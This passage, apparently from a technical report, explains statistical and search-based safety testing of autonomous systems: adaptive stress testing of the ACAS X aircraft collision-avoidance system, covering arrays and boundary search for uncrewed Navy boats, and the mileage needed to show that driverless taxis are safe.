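The simplest way to use an encounter model is Monte Carlo simulation: generating many random encounters, running each one and counting the failures. If *k* out of *N* encounters end in a near mid-air collision, the estimated probability is *k*/*N*. Multiplying this by the number of encounters per flight hour gives the rate of near mid-air collisions per flight hour. Testers often run the same encounters with and without the system, then divide the probability with it by the probability without it to get the risk ratio. A ratio of 0.1 means that the system removes 90% of the risk.

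*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) quotes results that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presented for ACAS Xa. On a set of almost six million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0218% with TCAS and 0.0174% with ACAS Xa, a reduction of 20%. The reductions on two other sets were 17% and 54%, so the benefit depends heavily on the encounters chosen.

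A rate of 0.0174% means that about one run in 5,700 ends in a near mid-air collision. The relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√*k* after *k* failures, so an error of 10% requires 100 failures, or some 570,000 runs. Computers can manage that easily, but finding out how the system fails is harder. A kind of failure that accounts for a thousandth of all near mid-air collisions will appear about once in 5.7 million runs, and almost all the other runs will end safely.

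Importance sampling reduces the waste by running dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each of those results less weight. Suppose that 1% of encounters are dangerous, that the system fails in 1% of those, and that it never fails elsewhere. The true failure rate is one in 10,000, so a million ordinary runs would produce about 100 failures. If the tester makes half the runs dangerous, 20,000 runs would produce about 100 failures. Dangerous encounters are now 50 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/50. The weighted total is 2 failures in 20,000 runs, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

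Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested doing this with the distance at which the aircraft would pass. With their example settings, about 17% of encounters would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody intervened. They kept some wide passes because an advisory can also steer two aircraft into a collision that would not otherwise have happened. But the tester has to know beforehand which situations are dangerous. Changing the passing distance also doesn't help find the particular sequence of turns and climbs that makes the system fail.

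### How adaptive stress testing works

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find such sequences, and applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, which the FAA was still developing. The method keeps the probability model but lets a search algorithm choose the events the simulator would normally leave to chance. These events, called disturbances, were the pilots' own turns, climbs and changes of speed in the ACAS X experiments. While an advisory was in force, the pilot's response to it determined the vertical movement, and the search still controlled the rest.

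This makes the simulation a sequential decision problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly acts, sees what happens and receives a reward. The decision-maker here is the search algorithm, acting as an opponent of ACAS X. A run proceeds as follows:

1. The search chooses the disturbances for the next second, such as a left turn by the second aircraft.
2. The simulator moves both aircraft, runs ACAS X on each and applies the pilots' responses to any advisory.
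3. The simulator reports how probable the disturbances were, whether a near mid-air collision has occurred, and how far apart the aircraft are.
4. These steps repeat until a near mid-air collision occurs or 50 steps have passed. The search then uses the rewards to make better choices in the next run.

The reward *R* has three cases:

*R* = *R*ᴇ, if the run ends in a near mid-air collision

*R* = −*d*, if the run ends without one

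*R* = log *p*(*x* | *s*), at every earlier step

Here *R*ᴇ is a fixed reward for finding a failure, and *d* is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run. The term *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability density of disturbance *x* when the simulation is in state *s*. The search tries to maximise the total reward over the run.

The logarithm is used because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose that two runs both end in failure. One needs three events, each with a probability of 1/10, so its overall probability is 1/1,000 and its logarithms add up to −6.9. The other needs two events, each with a probability of 1/2, and a violent swerve with a probability of 1/10,000, so its overall probability is 1/40,000 and its total is −10.6. The first run scores higher, so the search favours a failure made of mildly unusual events over one that needs a very improbable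 event. Without this term, the search could have one aircraft swerve into the other at the last moment, which no system could prevent.

The search uses the distance *d* as a rough guide to which safe runs came closest to failure. It is rough because an aircraft passing 150 feet directly above another does not count as a near mid-air collision, but one passing 400 feet away at the same height does. The reward for failure must be large enough that an unlikely failure scores higher than a likely safe run.

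Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm also used in programs that play Go. It builds a tree in which each branch is a choice of disturbance, and records the average reward of the runs that passed through each branch. At a point in the tree, it usually follows the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the branch's average reward, *N* is the number of visits to that point and *n* is the number of times the search has taken the branch. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early on the first promising one. The constant *c* sets how much it explores. From time to time the search also adds a new branch, and it completes each run with random choices.

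The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal memory the researchers could not read or reset, so they had the search choose random seeds instead of the disturbances themselves. Because the same list of seeds always reproduces the same run, the search could return to an earlier point by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds up to that point.

### What the searches found

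The counts of near mid-air collisions are not estimates of risk, because they depend on how hard the algorithm searched and because Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble.

| Target of the search | Aircraft | Starting situations | Runs per situation | Situations with a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of ACAS X | 2 | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
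| Failures of ACAS X | 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoids | 2 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoids | 2 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to the higher aircraft, but the two crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but too late. In other cases, an aircraft turned unusually fast, a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory before obeying it, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards the other as they were about to pass. Most failures had several causes, and Lee and colleagues judged many of them very unlikely in practice.

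The three-aircraft search exposed a fault in how the units coordinate. They work in pairs to settle which aircraft should climb and which should descend. Normally, if one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it stays level while they go around it. In the failures, all three received conflicting messages, so all three got the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, so the result is good evidence that the method can find real faults, but not that it finds faults the developers would have missed.

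Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with plain random simulation, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time increased, while random simulation found none. But random simulation is a weak baseline, and a comparison with importance sampling would have been more informative because that method also concentrates on dangerous cases.

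To compare ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side from the same seeds. The reward rose if the first system failed and fell if the second did. The search returned its ten best runs for each starting situation, and in 28 of these 27,000 runs ACAS X failed where TCAS did not. With the roles reversed, there were 39 runs in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. Lee and colleagues describe this as 39% more and as reassuring. Several of these runs came from the same starting situation, so it is better to count situations, which gives 10 for ACAS X failures and 22 for TCAS failures. If the two systems were equally easy to make fail, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

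The individual cases were more useful than the totals. In one of them, both aircraft were climbing or descending towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS issued no advisory, and they passed safely. ACAS X created a danger by instructing both to level off. They crossed in altitude before the pilots could comply, and a stronger advisory in the same direction then brought them back together. ACAS X is designed to wait longer than TCAS before alerting, to avoid unnecessary alerts, and Lee and colleagues traced such failures partly to this delay. TCAS sometimes reversed an advisory just as the aircraft crossed. In one run, the pilots' delayed responses then made the aircraft cross three times.

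Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, and the results became part of the safety case for ACAS X. RTCA, the American body that sets standards for aviation equipment, accepted the system in September 2018.

### The pilots inside the simulation

The simulated pilots always did exactly as instructed, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after any later one. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stroeve, 2023) collects evidence that real pilots are much less reliable. In radar data from around 20 large American airports, pilots responded to only 62% of advisories whose first instruction was to climb or descend. In a European analysis of 1,176 advisories of all kinds, pilots had ignored or opposed 10% of the first instructions eight seconds after receiving them, and had responded too weakly to another 31%.

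Some of these pilots may have been right. In an international survey, pilots' most common reason for not following an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft. A pilot who overrides the system for that reason may still trust it in cloud or at night.

The simulator assumed that pilots always obey advisories, so the search could find the most likely failures only among cases where they do. It could make pilots fly badly before they responded, but it could not make them ignore an advisory. If pilots ignore even one advisory in ten, many of the most likely real failures probably begin with an ignored advisory, and the search could not find them.

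Stroeve tested how much this matters by simulating encounters that would have ended in a near mid-air collision without either system. In encounters where aircraft both turned and changed their rate of climb or descent, 0.34% still ended in a near mid-air collision with ACAS Xa and 0.39% with TCAS when both pilots followed the advisories. When one pilot ignored every advisory, the rates rose to 4.0% with ACAS Xa and 3.3% with TCAS. The pilot's behaviour therefore affected the rate far more than the choice of system did, and it also changed which system did better. Stroeve drew no final conclusion about which system was better, because the encounters were artificial and all at about 12,000 feet, and the software was a development version.

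The risk of a near mid-air collision also depended on whether pilots reconsidered. Stroeve modelled pilots who had a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory. With ACAS Xa, 2.1% of encounters of the same kind ended in a near mid-air collision if the pilots stuck to their first decision, compared with 0.9% if they usually obeyed a later advisory. A test that models the pilot as a fixed delay can't detect this difference.

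### Pilots and controllers in the evaluation

European researchers asked pilots about ACAS Xa on a small scale. SESAR JU's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note*, from the European air traffic research programme, lists 17 automated simulations and one with people. In the simulation with people, airline and test pilots flew from Paris to London and back and received 12 advisories. They found the system acceptable except in one case, where the advisory came too late.

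Twelve advisories on one return trip are also far more than pilots normally get. Stroeve cites an estimate of about one advisory per 7,259 flight hours in the core of European airspace, so most pilots meet them rarely and without warning. This may help explain why pilots comply better in experiments than in service. Smith (2023) reports that helicopter pilots in a simulator followed every advisory from ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft, within the expected five seconds, but those pilots had come to the simulator to receive advisories.

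Air traffic controllers are indirect users of the system, because an advisory can take an aircraft off the path they assigned. Pilots must follow the advisory even if it contradicts the controller. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. Yet the European evaluation lists no trial with controllers. It measured compatibility with their work by counting alerts in simulated traffic.

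Those counts were mostly favourable. SESAR JU reports a 90% reduction in alerts for encounters in which one aircraft levels off 1,000 feet from another, although alerts increased when the aircraft had been climbing or descending slowly. It warns that ACAS Xa can produce unusual sequences, such as three reversals in a row, which pilots may find stressful and may not obey. The benefits of ACAS Xa therefore depend more on pilots obeying its alerts than the benefits of TCAS do. Counting alerts cannot show how a controller would cope with such a sequence. The note is inconsistent about training for pilots and controllers, describing it as helpful but not essential in one place and as required in another.

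The Europeans flew no trials of their own, though one team member helped with an FAA flight trial of an earlier version. Flight tests have continued for other uses of ACAS X. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026) describes flights near airports with remote pilots and simulated traffic. Such tests include far too few encounters to estimate a rare risk. They are better suited to checking the simulations' assumptions, such as how well the sensors work and how quickly a pilot reacts.

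### When the search finds nothing

Engineers can replay a failure found by the search and decide whether it could happen in real traffic. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, and they could not say whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The rule of three does not apply, because each run in the search depends on earlier ones. Formal verification, as used on NASA's Remote Agent, can rule out a failure, but only within a model simple enough to check completely.

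Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that finding the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the probability of any other. That limit applies to each sequence of events, not to their combined probability. If the most likely sequence has a probability of one in a million, a thousand others at one in two million each would together be 500 times as likely. The argument also requires the search to have found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that it can get stuck on a local maximum.

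The likelihoods are also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues give the altitude-crossing failure a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is useful only for ranking failures and is not the chance that this one will happen. Even the ranking is doubtful when runs differ in length, because a longer run multiplies more densities together. The density also leaves out how likely the starting situation was. In one failure, Lee and colleagues were not sure that real traffic could reach the aircraft's starting positions.

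The results depend most on how closely the simulator matches the world. The searches assumed perfect sensors, but Stroeve found that small measurement errors can change which advisory the system gives. In two runs with identical planned flight paths and one unresponsive pilot, the other pilot received different TCAS advisories. The advisory in the first run was to climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically. In the second it was to descend faster, and they passed 53 feet apart vertically.

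This undermines a standard shortcut in official evaluations, which simulate each encounter with perfect altimeters and then add altimeter errors to the final distance. In encounters with turns or changes in vertical rate, the shortcut underestimated the risk by 5 to 7% for TCAS and by 9 to 39% for ACAS Xa, compared with simulating the errors throughout. The shortcut therefore made ACAS Xa, the newer system, look better than it was. Stroeve suggests that the developers may have tuned ACAS Xa to results that already contained this error. Testing ACAS X on encounters and pilot models that were not used in its design would be the equivalent of the Remote Agent testers' separate requirements.

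### Searches since 2025

Newer work mostly tries to make the search more efficient or broader. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) uses a surrogate, a fast approximate model that predicts which scenarios will make the system fail, and corrects it as real test results come in. This found failures more efficiently, but the method still depends on the quality of the initial surrogate. If it is poor, the corrections may take longer in a complex system.

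Searches that concentrate on the area where failures seem most likely can miss failures elsewhere. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) addresses this problem for systems that learn by trial and error and seldom fail. The tester states which tasks are likely to cause failures, usually the hardest, and how confident they are. The method tests those tasks first but also spreads tests across the rest. This protects against a wrong guess about where the failures are, but the method still can't find failures whose cause is missing from the simulator.

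Adaptive stress testing has moved to other vehicles. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships' systems, keeping the opponent that chooses disturbances and the reward for likely failures. The transfer is fairly easy because the method needs no access to the inside of the system. The probability model is harder to replace. Kochenderfer and colleagues had more than 21 million flight hours of radar data, and testers without comparable records must rely on their own assumptions about which failures are likeliest. They can still choose a varied set of conditions by design, or search for the boundary between success and failure, without knowing how often each condition occurs.

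## Uncrewed boats: choosing a small set of tests from a vast number

The US Navy's uncrewed boats are too new to have records comparable to the radar records used to test ACAS X. Trials at sea are also slow and expensive, and can endanger people. Testers therefore have to pick a few conditions from which they can learn as much as possible, usually with the help of simulations.

### The 2025 accidents off California

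On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Emergency responders rescued the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who, citing a preliminary investigation, blamed an "inadvertent command" to the engine. The Navy did not say whether a person or a malfunction had caused the command.

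A second accident happened in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. According to Reuters journalist David Jeans, Saronic built one of these boats and BlackSea Technologies built the other. His sources said the boat in the June accident was also BlackSea's.

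The causes remain unclear. The Navy and both builders declined to comment to Reuters. One unnamed person with direct knowledge said that software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software, had contributed to both accidents. The Pentagon paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, but Jeans does not say whether its software was controlling either boat.

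If that account is right, the trials tested how well one company's boat worked with another company's software. Such a combination can fail even if each part works alone. The person in danger in June was an indirect user of the uncrewed boat.

The Navy kept using both types of boat. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that BlackSea's GARC took part in sinking a retired warship in July 2026. Shortly before, US forces had used three of Saronic's Corsairs to strike an Iranian naval base. These uses are weak evidence of autonomy, at least for the GARC, which people steer by hand or set to follow a target on radar.

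### Covering arrays

Suppose ten factors in a boat trial, such as darkness, rain and a weak radio link, can each be present or absent. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many to try at sea. But if each failure depends on at most three factors, testers only have to include every three-way setting, such as "dark, raining, no fog", in at least one trial. There are 120 ways to choose three factors from ten, and each trio has eight settings, so there are 960 three-way settings.

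Each test includes 120 of these settings, one for every trio of factors. Eight tests would be enough if they never repeated a setting, but with ten factors some repetition is unavoidable. The 13 tests below cover all 960 settings. Testers call a set of tests like this a covering array.

| Test | Dark | Rain | Fog | High waves | Strong current | Other boats | Low fuel | Weak GPS | Weak radio | Radar fault |
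|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
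| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only test 8 has darkness and rain without fog, so removing it would leave that combination untested. If the boat fails test 8, the tester doesn't know which of the 120 three-way settings was responsible. Further tests that change one factor at a time can narrow this down.

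The number of tests grows slowly as testers add factors, but quickly as they add settings per factor or try to cover larger combinations. With the 20 four-setting factors from the first section, covering every combination of settings for any three factors takes at least 4³, or 64, tests. Covering every combination for any six takes at least 4⁶, or 4,096. A navy can run that many tests in a simulator but not at sea, so testers need to know how large a combination they have to cover. NASA's all-pairs tests of the Remote Agent could miss a bug that appeared only when three factors had particular values.

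### How many factors combine to cause a failure

Most of the evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) discuss recalls of medical devices with faulty software. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes one such device, which failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow to less than 2.2 litres per minute. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in the recalls, and the most complex flaw appeared only when four conditions were combined. However, only 109 of the 342 recalls were described in enough detail to count the conditions. Simple failures are probably easier to explain, so the 97% may be too high.

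An early summary by Kuhn covered six studies, in which the largest number of interacting factors behind a failure ranged from four to six. He called the data "certainly not conclusive". In one of the studies, on TCAS, the researchers had planted the errors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* now states more firmly that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, citing NIST research from 1999 to 2004.

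NIST's *Autonomous Systems* also applies this figure to autonomous systems, and suggests that testing all five-way to seven-way combinations can provide high assurance. This is questionable for learned behaviour. In ordinary code, a fault may be in a condition that a programmer wrote, such as "if altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2", and few programmers write conditions with seven parts. A neural network has no such written conditions. Its output depends on many inputs at once through learned weights, so nothing in its structure limits a failure to six factors. NIST describes testing such systems as an unsolved problem.

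In NIST's driving example, the bright sky and a white truck's colour, height and angle all contributed to a fatal crash. People identified these four factors after the crash, so the case shows that a few factors can describe an automated car's failure, but not that they usually can. An experiment on automated driving by Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), which NIST also quotes, gives better evidence. Tests that covered every combination of settings for any three factors found every type of fault on the researchers' list, while random and search-based tests did not always do so. But a list of known fault types can't show how many factors it would take to trigger an unknown fault.

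The six-factor figure is therefore most useful for the conventional parts of a boat's software, such as the links between programs that reportedly failed in California. It is much less reliable for a neural network that recognises other vessels in camera images.

### Repeated runs and designed experiments

Testers usually run each row of a covering array once, which is not enough for a non-deterministic boat. If a combination makes the boat fail 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the problem. Nine runs have a 96% chance of showing at least one failure.

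In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019), researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) measured such variation in a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to explore two areas, avoid obstacles and no-go areas, and return to a recovery point. Its estimate of its position drifted, and the current varied at random. The researchers ran each of 40,000 scenarios ten times. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely in one, failed part of its mission but stayed safe in another, and completed the mission but broke a safety rule in the third.

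A designed experiment is a set of runs arranged so that testers can estimate the effect of each factor and how that effect depends on the other factors. Suppose a boat misses its waypoint by an average of 5 metres in calm water with good GPS, 10 metres when only the current is strong, and 10 metres when only the GPS is weak. If the two effects simply added together, the boat would miss by 15 metres in a strong current with weak GPS. If it misses by 40 metres instead, the factors interact, and testers can discover this only by running the boat under both conditions at once.

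Repeated runs also show how much the result varies, which can matter more than the average. Suppose the distance at which a boat passes a no-go area is normally distributed with an average of 50 metres. If the standard deviation is 10 metres, the boat will enter the area less than once in a million runs, but if it is 25 metres, the boat will enter about once in 44 runs.

If testers do all the runs with good GPS in the morning and the rest in the afternoon, they can mistake the effect of a change in the tide for an effect of the GPS. Doing the runs in random order reduces this risk.

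Pass or fail results give little information per run. Five successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Distances give more, and Mullins and colleagues found that they also remain useful when the vehicle's navigation drifts. As the researchers increased the drift, a map of passes and failures became so blurred that it separated the outcomes no better than chance, but a map based on the vehicle's distances from its waypoint and recovery point stayed clear. The distance map helped them distinguish a vehicle that navigated badly from one that had made a different decision.

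*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018), a doctoral dissertation based on the same project, describes a scenario in which small errors in estimated position made the vehicle decide to return at different times. As a result, it had a 50% chance of getting home safely and a 50% chance of hitting an obstacle on the way back. Averaging the two routes would give a route that the vehicle never took.

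Testers can save runs by first trying many factors with few runs, then dropping the factors that hardly matter and repeating the important conditions more often. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a similar approach, starting with small, focused experiments and building towards operational testing. Mullins's team also worked in stages to prepare for a sea trial. They removed six factors by dropping three small obstacles from the simulation, because the obstacles' positions rarely changed the outcome. The danger is that testers may drop a factor that hardly matters in the simulation but is important at sea.

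### Searching for the boundary

Covering arrays and most designed experiments use only a few settings per factor, so they can miss a change that happens between two settings. In one of APL's simulated missions, a small shift in an obstacle's position determined whether the vehicle had a collision or safely turned back. The researchers call such a place a performance boundary and argue that tests are most informative near one, because tests reveal little where the vehicle is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail.

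APL built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to find performance boundaries. Unlike adaptive stress testing, the tool does not need to know how likely each condition is. It works as follows:

1. The tester lists the factors, their ranges and the measures of success.
2. The tool simulates a first batch of randomly chosen scenarios.
3. It fits a model that estimates, from earlier runs, how outcomes vary around any untried scenario.
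4. It generates many candidate scenarios and gives each a score. The score is high where nearby outcomes differ and earlier runs are far apart.
5. It simulates the candidates with the highest scores, then returns to step 3 until it has used up its allotted runs.
6. It groups the runs by outcome and pairs each run with its closest neighbour that had a different outcome. Close pairs mark the boundaries.

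The score in Mullins's main version is

*s*ᵍ × *d*ᵛ,

where *s* measures how much the outcomes of the nearest earlier runs differ, and *d* is the average distance to those runs. The exponents *g* and *v* set the balance between refining known boundaries and exploring elsewhere. For outcomes such as pass and fail, *s* is the share of pairs of neighbours that disagree. If two of four neighbours passed and two failed, four of the six pairs disagree, so *s* is 0.67. With both exponents set to 1, a candidate at an average distance of 0.1 from these neighbours scores 0.067, and one at 0.3 scores 0.2. The tool would choose the more distant candidate.

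With this formula, a small pocket of failures that the first batch missed can stay hidden, because *s* and the score are both zero whenever all the neighbours passed, however far away they are. For the sea trial, Mullins reduced this risk by allocating 30,000 of 150,000 simulated scenarios to a search of the whole space.

*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version that used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at each untried point and how uncertain that prediction is. The model's computing time rises with the cube of the number of runs, so the nearest-neighbour version suits large searches better.

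Mullins compared the adaptive search with a Sobol sequence, which spreads tests evenly instead of choosing them at random. He used artificial functions whose boundaries he knew, and counted the runs each method needed to sample 90% of the boundary. With sharp boundaries, the adaptive search needed 500 runs and the Sobol sequence 1,100 for two factors, and 12,100 and 26,200 for three. On a function with both gradual and abrupt changes, they needed 700 and 800. The reduction in runs therefore depends on how abruptly the outcome changes.

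The gain was smaller in a realistic simulation with 18 factors, including the start time, the positions of obstacles and the order of tasks. Mullins submitted a million runs for each method. About 850,000 were valid with even sampling and 883,000 with the adaptive search. Nobody knew where the true boundaries were, so he measured how close each run was to one with a different outcome. The adaptive runs were about 10% closer on average. The adaptive search also found at least 50% more examples of every type of boundary except the most common one.

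A million runs is very few for 18 factors, because a grid of that size would have only about two values per factor. Scenarios that the tool treats as close can therefore be quite different. A distance of 0.01 on Mullins's measure could mean a shift of 27 minutes in the start time or 457 metres in the position of a small obstacle.

Randomness in the outcomes also reduces the gain from adaptive search. Mullins and colleagues widened the uncertain region around an artificial boundary until outcomes overlapped across the whole space, and the adaptive search then did no better than even sampling.

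### Ten scenarios in the water

In November 2017, Mullins's team took the results to a Navy test range at Keyport, Washington. Their vehicle was an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped craft about 1.5 metres long. They could make at most 24 runs, so they chose ten scenarios from about 120,000 simulated ones. The ten formed five pairs, with the two scenarios in each pair on opposite sides of a boundary. One pair tested when the vehicle would give up on a waypoint because it was too close to a no-go area.

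Before the trial, the team simulated about 2,000 small variations of each chosen scenario. The simulations showed that several scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the original search had suggested, and that some were close to boundaries it had missed. The team prepared modified versions of the two riskiest pairs in case the vehicle behaved differently in the water.

The team needed the modified versions because the tidal data in the simulation had almost no relationship to the real currents. The vehicle's speed also differed from the simulation, although Mullins describes it as faster in one place and slower in another. Two pairs matched the simulation closely, but bad weather limited one of them to a single run of each scenario. In a third, the vehicle made the expected decision about the waypoint but then took a different route. In the other two, both scenarios fell on the same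 side of the boundary until the team adjusted them.

Mullins concluded that the simulations had predicted all the behaviours, counting those found in the small variations. That is a fair result for the method as a whole, but only two of the five pairs behaved as the original search had predicted. The team ran no randomly chosen scenarios for comparison, so we can't tell from the trial how much more they learned by testing near boundaries.

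The trial tested the vehicle's decisions much more than its sensing. The Iver2 had no sonar to detect obstacles, so the team used virtual no-go areas and simulated the sonar readings. They also left out some boundaries caused by non-deterministic software faults, which are among the hardest faults to find by other means, because they didn't have enough time in the water to test these boundaries properly.

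### Measuring coverage

The 13 boat tests cover 1.3% of all combinations, 100% of three-way settings and at most 81% of four-way settings. Testers can also calculate these percentages for tests they have already run, and NIST offers a tool that lists the combinations those tests missed. Boundary coverage is the share of a performance boundary that has a test close by. Testers can calculate it exactly only if they already know where the boundary is.

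Measures of how much of the software the tests exercise are less useful here. Code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. A neural network typically runs the same code for every image, so a single image could give full coverage. Researchers have also tried counting how many of a network's artificial neurons the tests activate, but NIST doubts that this count is very informative about safety.

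The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook defines coverage as the range of input conditions "under which the system is understood". This is a sensible goal, but the definition doesn't include a way to measure understanding, so testers still have to state the factors, their settings and the size of the combinations covered.

The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations, and says that fast simulations can examine trillions of scenarios. That would be about a million times as many as Mullins submitted for each method in his 18-factor study, but it would still only match a grid with fewer than five values for each of those 18 factors, so reducing the number of factors helps more than adding computing power.

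The guidebook lists both statistical test design and automated boundary testing as ways to improve coverage, and warns that good coverage is harder to achieve when small changes in conditions affect performance. APL's results support combining the two methods, because boundary search loses much of its advantage when there are many irrelevant factors or a lot of randomness. Testers can use designed experiments to find the factors that matter, search for boundaries among those, and then repeat runs near each boundary.

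### Factors nobody listed

All these coverage figures leave out any factor that nobody thought to list, and no calculation on the list can make up for the omission. A plan for testing how boats navigate and avoid collisions could cover every six-way combination of settings and still omit the case where a boat's engine starts while it is under tow.

Testers can still look for signs that a factor is missing from their list. If runs with identical listed settings vary more than known sources of randomness can explain, something unlisted is probably affecting them. A mismatch between simulation and sea trial is another sign, as with the tides at Keyport. Neither sign appears if the missing factor stays constant during the tests and matches the simulation.

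Testers can also estimate how likely they are to meet a new kind of surprise. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance of seeing a new kind of thing next is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose a team spends 40 days at sea, meets at most one surprise a day, and sees six kinds of surprise exactly once. The chance that the next day will bring a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%. This estimate applies only if the next day's conditions resemble those of the trials, so it would not hold for a first deployment in Arctic waters.

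Engineers can also start from the possible harm instead of the conditions. The guidebook recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers ask when it could be dangerous to give each command, omit it or give it at the wrong time. For "start engine", they should consider the case where a support boat is attached. Engineers can still miss dangers this way, but a boat has far fewer commands than there are possible conditions at sea.

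Finally, testers can limit the damage from whatever they have missed. A switch that physically disconnects the engine during towing would protect the captain of the support boat whether the command came from a person, a software fault or something nobody had considered.

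## Driverless taxis: evidence from miles driven, and the people outside the car

A driverless taxi carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The largest American operator, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars drive themselves only in certain areas and conditions. If the software cannot interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote worker and use the answer to continue driving.

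Most of the evidence about these taxis comes from normal service. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In normal service, the cars meet real conditions as often as those conditions occur, so nobody has to guess which ones to include, as the boat testers had to. But the other people on the road take part in the test without having agreed to it.

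### How many miles are enough

In 2016, when Google's fleet had only 55 cars, two researchers at the RAND Corporation worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance without a death that would support a rate no higher than this, with 95% confidence, is

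*n* ≈ 3/*p* = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even this is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, since the margin of error after *x* deaths is roughly 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before release. Injuries are a more practical measure. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

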